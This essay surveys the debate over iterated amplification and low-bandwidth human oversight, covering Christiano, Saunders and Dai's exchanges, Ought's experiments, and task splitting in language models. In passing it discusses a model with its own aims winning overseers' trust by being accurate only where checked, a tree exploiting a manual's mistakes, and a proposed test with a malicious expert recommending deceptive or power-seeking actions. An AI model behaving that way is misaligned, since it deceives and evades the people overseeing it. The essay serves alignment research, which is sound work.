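Christiano's best case for recovering unspoken knowledge was a game about pictures, which Saunders quotes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Two debaters try to convince a judge about what an image contains. One says the image shows a cat because the animal has pointed ears. Asked to justify this, the debater says that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and continues with simpler and simpler claims. If the disagreement comes down to a single pixel, the judge is allowed to look at that pixel.

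Christiano had played three rounds and believed an honest debater could win quite easily. Overseers could then follow the same chain of claims in the other direction, from pixels to lines to ears to a cat. A single pixel is well within the input size he considered probably safe.

Dai replied with the example of photographs of two people who look alike. Anyone who knows them can reliably tell them apart by slight differences in their features, but may be unable to say from memory what those differences are, in which case the honest debater has no simpler claim to offer.

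A debater with both photographs might still find a difference by measuring, for instance, the distance between the eyes. This would be a new procedure for telling faces apart, and it wouldn't use the knowledge that lets a friend do it at a glance. Saunders accepted that performance might have to come from such methods. He preferred to say that in low-bandwidth amplification, humans work out how to reason explicitly and the AI learns from that. He thought it inaccurate to describe this as an AI learning from humans how to reason.

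### Ought's experiments with people

Ought tried several ways of dividing up work between 2018 and 2020. In the first, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*, programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical programming problems. Each programmer started with the notes and code left by earlier ones. The organisers estimated that one programmer working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

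That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would often have been enough for one person. But players spread their time very unevenly, most had little practice, and Goldhaber and Evans warn that they made no rigorous comparison with solo work. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of an error in one line of code that nobody found in a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled sometimes spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players had limited time but could read whatever they liked, so the relay is better evidence about high-bandwidth overseers than about restricted ones.

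Ought (2019) then switched its experiments from splitting up the work itself to splitting up the job of checking an expert's work, with judges who could read only 650 characters.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), which Saunders worked on, came closer to testing Dai's argument. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations, while a second expert added quotations against the subclaims. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges found any step unlikely, the whole claim counted as false.

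People who saw only the claim guessed correctly for 20 of 51 reviews, so the claim alone did not reveal the answer. With the full argument split among judges, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, or 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The researchers chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data, and other rules lowered the accuracy to 59% or 55%.

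Some of the errors fit Dai's prediction closely. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", and the judges couldn't tell that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Remarks scattered through the review made this clear, including one about a college graduate, but no 200-character quotation could convey it. Ought found that without context, a literal reading of irony or figurative language often seemed more plausible. True claims could also be hard to support with quotations. One review praised a film mainly by describing scene after scene of small cruelties that the heroine endures, and no single sentence conveyed the praise.

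These judges had far more to work with than a low-bandwidth overseer, since some of them could read about 600 characters and people who had read the whole review prepared every step. But they had nothing like Saunders's manual. Ought suggested training participants to deal with figurative language and breaking the steps down further, but had not yet tried either. The result shows that context gets lost even with a fairly high character limit, but not how much of it good instructions could restore.

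### Language models that split up their work

Language models have since learned to translate very well from enormous amounts of text, without anyone writing down the rules. This supports Dai's view that such knowledge comes from seeing large pieces of text, and it is the kind of direct learning that he thought might work better than a tree of literal-minded agents. Developers now often make these models divide long tasks among copies of themselves. Because they do this mainly for reliability and each copy can read far more than a sentence, the results give some evidence about how much a limited view hurts performance, but they don't test human overseers or protection against attacks.

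The most favourable result comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), in which language model calls, each handling a single step, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Each call needs only the current position and the rule for the next move, which fit easily into a short prompt. The puzzle doesn't require any knowledge that its designers couldn't state.

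Long documents are harder. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a system in which a model could pass parts of a document to copies of itself. Models without special training generally used it poorly. Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, delegated so much that a 100-question test cost $300, and it then overcounted. Models that received the whole document did better. The developers concluded that ordinary training teaches models little about how to split up a document, and they then taught a smaller model a strategy for it. This is mildly encouraging for the idea of a manual, because it treats splitting as a skill that someone can work out and teach.

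*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a way to think about when splitting pays. Models tend to make more mistakes as they read more. In one test of older models, 11 of 13 scored less than half as well with about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of text as they did with short texts. Splitting avoids some of these mistakes, but it introduces others wherever one piece depends on another. If a model fails each step with probability ε, its loss per step is

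−log(1 − ε)

and the losses add up over the task. Suppose a single agent fails 1% of steps because it has too much to read, while agents with short inputs fail 0.2%. Over 100 steps the single agent succeeds 37% of the time and the divided system 82%, before counting anything lost between agents. The divided system stays ahead as long as the handovers, taken together, preserve what is needed more than about 45% of the time. These figures are only illustrative. In Dai's cases the handovers would do much worse, because nobody can pass on knowledge that they can't express.

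Deciding what to hand over is also difficult. In the systems that *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) examines, a helper does not see the main agent's context, so the main agent has to supply everything the helper needs, often repeating the same information to several helpers. The main agent can at least read the context before it chooses, but a low-bandwidth overseer has to choose which pointers to pass on without having read what they point to. The manual would therefore have to include guidance on what tends to matter for each kind of question.

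## Whether a manual is only a program, and whether its errors can be corrected

If an overseer only carries out the instructions in a manual, a computer could do the same job. Wei Dai raised this point with Saunders in the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*. Saunders had suggested that AI researchers could train an overseer to find the ambiguities in a request with the help of assistants. Dai thought that preparing this training would be as hard as writing an algorithm that models people and reliably detects errors in its own model. He argued that overseers who see only small pieces can't use their ordinary ability to understand people, so they would be "human transistors" performing mechanical steps, and he asked why researchers shouldn't program those steps into a computer.

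### What people add to the instructions

Saunders answered that instructions in ordinary language are much easier to write than a formal algorithm, though harder to verify. Dai asked for an instruction that would be hard to program. Saunders returned to his example of a query about one word in a hidden sentence, where the overseer asks about each meaning the word might have. He said that a programmer with a dictionary could easily reproduce this, but that without one, preparing a person who already knows what words mean takes far less work. Dai was not satisfied, since dictionaries exist and are not very expensive to make.

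In a better example from Christiano, an overseer reads "List some facts that relate humans, age, and the ocean" and answers that young humans do not know how to swim in the ocean. This requires only general knowledge, not context. A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 170 billion different sets of three words, so no programmer could write out the facts for all of them. The example supports Christiano's claim that people restricted to small inputs can still do much more than hand-written code. It also shows how tight the restriction is, because even three freely chosen words allow more than the 10⁸ inputs he felt fairly safe about. A language model can now answer such questions too, so the example is no longer much of a reason to use people in particular.

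Saunders also wanted the manual to be less than a complete program. The training could cover only how to avoid incorrigible actions, and overseers would use their own judgement to choose among the remaining actions. Dai asked how this would help someone who can't find the ambiguity. Saunders explained that he had meant corrigibility in Christiano's sense, which does not require skill at finding ambiguities. His approach would leave overseers some choices that the manual doesn't determine, but it wouldn't make them better at understanding the user.

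### Slow algorithms and the 50% estimate

Christiano thought speed was the more important advantage. Researchers might find an algorithm that reasons well but is exponentially slow, and amplification could make it competitive with deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), which trains a neural network by rewarding it for good results. If an algorithm splits every question into ten and goes ten levels deep, running it in full requires answering ten billion questions at the bottom level. Once an assistant has learned to predict the answers one level below the top, the same question takes only ten calls to the assistant.

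Dai pointed out that this plan needs no human overseer, only an algorithm. He added that another way of approximating the algorithm might work as well, since many approximation methods exploit the structure of a particular problem. Christiano said that any method competitive with deep RL would be a fine replacement, but he knew of none. He doubted that the algorithm's form would suggest one, because the approximation has to draw on the power of the same training methods it competes with.

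Such an algorithm is the explicit core in Christiano's 50% estimate, which assumes that amplification works. If W means that amplification works and E means that an explicit algorithm can replace the human at the start, his estimate is

P(E | W) ≈ 0.5, so P(E and W) ≈ 0.5 × P(W)

The estimate gives the explicit version an even chance of working if amplification works, so someone who gives amplification one chance in five and accepts the estimate should give the explicit version one chance in ten. The estimate does not cover whether researchers will find the algorithm.

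In half of the cases where amplification works, an explicit algorithm is enough. Dai is then right that the manual could be a program and that the people in the tree are dispensable, though amplification would still be needed to run the algorithm fast enough. In the other half, success depends on ways of reasoning that nobody has made explicit, so people, or models that imitate them, are essential, and a manual can only guide them. Christiano did not share Dai's intuition that researchers probably can't find a corrigible core for reasoning unless they can write it as code.

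### Solving the problems of reasoning beforehand

Amplification appealed partly because researchers would not have to solve everything first. Daniel Dewey, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had compared it with "highly reliable agent design", a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) research programme aimed at a formal understanding of how an advanced AI should reason. Dewey expected a system to cope better with unforeseen problems if it learned to reason in ways people endorse. The formal approach works only if researchers notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system.

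In 2019, Dai quoted Dewey to Saunders and asked whether the manual brought back the same burden. If Alice's team has to work out all the responses beforehand and Bob only applies them, the team has to foresee every important mistake.

Saunders partly agreed. A lookup table needs some way to resolve all mistakes, which could take a lot of resources, whereas people who use a manual can repair some of them. If a question reads "When did [1] begn?", Bob will understand it, but a table without that exact entry will fail. The writers of a table could add misspelled versions of each question, but "When did [1] begin?" alone has 300 variants with one wrong letter. They could also add a thousand questions that check whether an answer is sensible. A table can therefore be far larger than the compact theory MIRI was looking for, and the extra entries can protect against some errors. Saunders concluded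 that the problem might be easier than MIRI's but was still tricky, and he admitted that overseers with very small inputs could notice and repair only a limited range of mistakes.

Bob's ability to repair mistakes also makes him harder to test. He can fix a misspelled question only because he is free to depart from the exact text, and that freedom also lets him misread a correct question. The more the team relies on his judgement, the less it can infer from testing him on a sample of questions about how he will handle the rest.

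In his answer about MIRI's work, Christiano said he would have supported it much more if he had thought it was making the best possible progress towards an algorithm for amplification to approximate. He didn't think decision theory was a good place to start, because a successful system must be able to postpone such questions. On this view, the manual's writers need only explain how to recognise and defer hard questions, not solve them all, though, as Dai had noted, this still takes some philosophical competence.

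### Which step was at fault?

Even a careful team will make mistakes, so the system needs a way to learn from them. Dai asked what would happen if a customer sent back a batch of badly translated sentences. A neural network adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, by gradient descent. For each weight w, the training program calculates how a small change would affect the error L, and then updates the weight:

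w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the size of the step. Backpropagation makes these calculations efficient by working backwards from the output. A tree of overseers has no such weights. It consists of sentences, and nobody can calculate how the error would change if a sentence were slightly different.

Having a question answered in several ways does not help if every overseer misunderstands the same word, or if the whole field of linguistics is wrong about some concept. Saunders accepted that the system might then be unable to recover in the middle of a task without reinventing linguistics. He thought it could recover if someone told it afterwards that the final answer was wrong, and he illustrated this with a vase:

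1. The system acts in a room with a vase, and the overseers don't know that the vase can break.
2. One overseer, N, looks in a shared database for anything relevant about the vase, finds nothing and carries on.
3. The vase breaks, and the system receives negative feedback.
4. The system works out that it would have made a better decision if the database had contained the fact that vases are breakable, and adds it.
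5. The next time, N finds the entry and the system handles the vase with more care.

Step 4 is crucial because each overseer understood only a small part of the original decision. Saunders proposed tracing the error backwards from a point in the tree where the system now knows the right answer. For each subquestion, an overseer asks how a different reply would have made the result more correct, and repeats this one level down. Saunders hoped that overseers who understood each step might do better than gradient descent, which considers only the effect of small changes.

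Dai saw several difficulties. An overseer may have combined the replies wrongly even though every reply was correct. A wrong result can also have several possible causes. In the tariff tree, an overseer asks whether the tariff became law after the slump began. If the reply "Yes" turned out to be wrong, either date or the comparison could be at fault. For an ambiguous sentence, the tree may contain two huge branches that estimate how likely each meaning is, and the customer's complaint shows only that the wrong meaning was chosen. A programmer debugging translation software can look at an intermediate result and judge whether it makes sense, but an overseer who sees only pointers can't.

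He also feared that the search would take exponential time. Saunders replied that a backward pass need not take more work than the original computation, because the system visits each overseer's step once and does a fixed amount of work there. Like backpropagation, it could adjust all the suspect replies at once and correct any new errors on the next pass. If it had to test combinations, 20 doubtful replies with two possible versions each would give about a million. Saunders hoped that understanding the steps would rule out most of them. Tracing an error takes more work after distillation, because a trained model gives its answer directly and someone would first have to expand that answer into a tree again.

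Tracing would work only if the overseers' steps used stored information that the system could change. In the vase example, only a fact is missing, so the manual can stay as it is. But if the manual required overseers to check the database only when dealing with living things, adding facts about vases would achieve nothing, because nobody would look them up. In the extreme version of Saunders's proposal, the database also holds the method for every operation, so feedback can change the methods too. The system could then repair its manual, but the tests that Alice's team ran on the original would no longer cover the instructions in use.

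### A store of experience

Christiano did not expect to trace errors in this way. When something goes wrong, he would add the case to a store of experience, or update a short summary of that store, and rely on the mechanism that uses it to make decisions. Nobody would need to find out which overseer was to blame for the vase. He wanted a system that, given unlimited computing power, makes fewer errors than a deep RL agent, rather than one that makes the same errors and corrects them in the same way.

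Saunders thought this left the hard part unexplained. If every overseer has to consult all past experience before every decision, each decision takes far too much work. If the system keeps only a summary, something has to decide what belongs in it. Christiano replied that it was acceptable for the whole tree to require an enormous amount of work, since the trained model never runs it. The summary still matters for the human overseers, because a low-bandwidth overseer can read only a tiny part of any record.

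Dai asked what the decision mechanism could be. Suppose the overseers lack the concept of implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating. The mechanism would have to invent the concept, and a system that can do that can presumably do science in general. No failed task could then be evidence against the plan, since a defender could always say the system would invent whatever it needed.

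Christiano answered that a deep RL agent learns from experience without doing scientific research, and that amplification should use the same mechanism. He accepted that this would take some trial and error. Anyone predicting the output of a sealed box that contains a random circuit of 20 logic gates must at some point guess and check. But he wanted to keep trial and error to a minimum, because choosing whole trees by their results would bring back "all the normal problems with ML". For example, the search could select a tree that scores well by exploiting a mistake in the manual.

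The two also disagreed about whether the system would notice its methods getting worse. Dai was concerned about how it learns what people value, which it would at first have to improvise. It might make a harmful change to this method, or improve it too slowly, without realising. Christiano agreed that recognising one's own errors may be hard, but saw no reason to expect the system to be consistently overconfident. He argued that if it behaves reasonably in the short run, it must already be sophisticated enough to avoid catastrophic overconfidence. This is plausible for mistakes with visible results, such as a broken vase, but less reassuring for mistakes about values, which people may not recognise either.

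### Subtasks that are harder than the task

Christiano accepted one strict limit on amplification: learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the task itself. Distillation happens after every round, so later rounds can't build on a subtask that the model can't learn.

Dai's example of the molecule tests this limit, because a simulation is much harder to learn than a direct prediction. An overseer who doesn't know quantum mechanics would have to discover it first. In general, an exact description of 50 interacting particles with two states each takes about 10¹⁵ numbers, whereas a neural network can learn from measured molecules without representing such a description.

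Christiano agreed that many branches of the tree would get stuck with distillation between rounds, although the complete tree would solve the problem easily. Dai asked why the overseers should use the tree at all to look for a pattern that predicts well. They could instead train an auxiliary model on the measurements, check it with whatever tools they have for seeing inside models, and use it in the next round. Christiano said the scheme could end up looking like that, though he thought there were more natural ways to combine the two. Amplification would probably still have to reproduce or verify most of the work the model does implicitly.

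The manual would have to limit how far overseers trust an opaque model. A good record on molecules that people have measured is a reason to trust the model on similar molecules. It is a weaker reason to trust the model on claims that nobody can check, because a model with aims of its own could try to win people's trust by being accurate wherever they check.

These limits matter because developers are unlikely to use a safe system that is much weaker or more expensive than an unsafe one. In 2019, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger thought low-bandwidth oversight was unlikely to be competitive, though he would have liked it to work. He preferred to filter out strange inputs. He also expected people to leave the process fairly early, once the model had learned to split questions and could consult copies of itself. If so, a manual would matter mainly through what the model learns from its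 first human teachers. The person Hubinger was answering recalled that Christiano was evenly divided between high and low bandwidth when he last discussed it.

Earlier that year, Dai had suggested that the comparison with programming also matters to whether amplification can compete. If amplification is a heavily restricted way of writing programs by hand, it will probably do worse than less restricted ways, which already do worse than machine learning. The argument is weaker if the people or models in the tree contribute knowledge that nobody has to write down, as they do in the question about humans, age and the ocean.

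### Written rules for language models

Developers now write long documents, called model specs, that set out how their language models should behave. These specs give some evidence about how far written rules determine behaviour, although they guide models rather than human overseers, and the models can read far more than a sentence at a time.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test of twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios, each of which forces a choice between values. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, they violated the specs 5 to 13 times as often as usual. The researchers attributed the problems to principles that contradict each other, rules too coarse to distinguish better responses from worse ones, and ambiguous wording. They also found that model families differed systematically in which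 values they prioritized, even where the developers had similar training objectives.

An overseer's manual could have all of these faults. For example, a requirement to keep the user informed may conflict with one to keep messages short, and two overseers may resolve the conflict differently. The researchers recommend using disagreement between models to find the parts of a spec that need clarification, and think the method could extend to rules about safety. Alice's team could do the same by giving a draft to many people like Bob and rewriting the entries on which they differ, though this would miss any mistake that every reader makes.

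### The proposal since 2019

No overseer's manual, or test of one, appears to have been published. In 2018 Christiano hoped for experiments showing in detail how people can split complex tasks and where a split might introduce incorrigible optimisation. Ought's later work with film reviews measured whether judges reached the right answer, which is a different question.

Liam Donovan proposed a more relevant test in the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* A malicious expert would recommend deceptive or power-seeking actions to an agent in a simulated environment, and a tree of overseers who lacked the context would have to detect every such recommendation. A commenter replied that Ought had no plans to run this test but that it would be interesting. Running it with and without a manual would show whether the instructions help.

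Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, from November 2025, still lists iterated amplification among the philosophical and alignment ideas whose problems he has tried to make clear, and links to his 2018 post. The entry contains no new argument, so it doesn't show what he now thinks of Christiano's and Saunders's replies. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* he says it is more important to make obscure problems understandable to decision makers than to work on them directly. He adds that some of the problems on his list have become easier for others to see, but doesn't say whether those with iterated amplification are among them.
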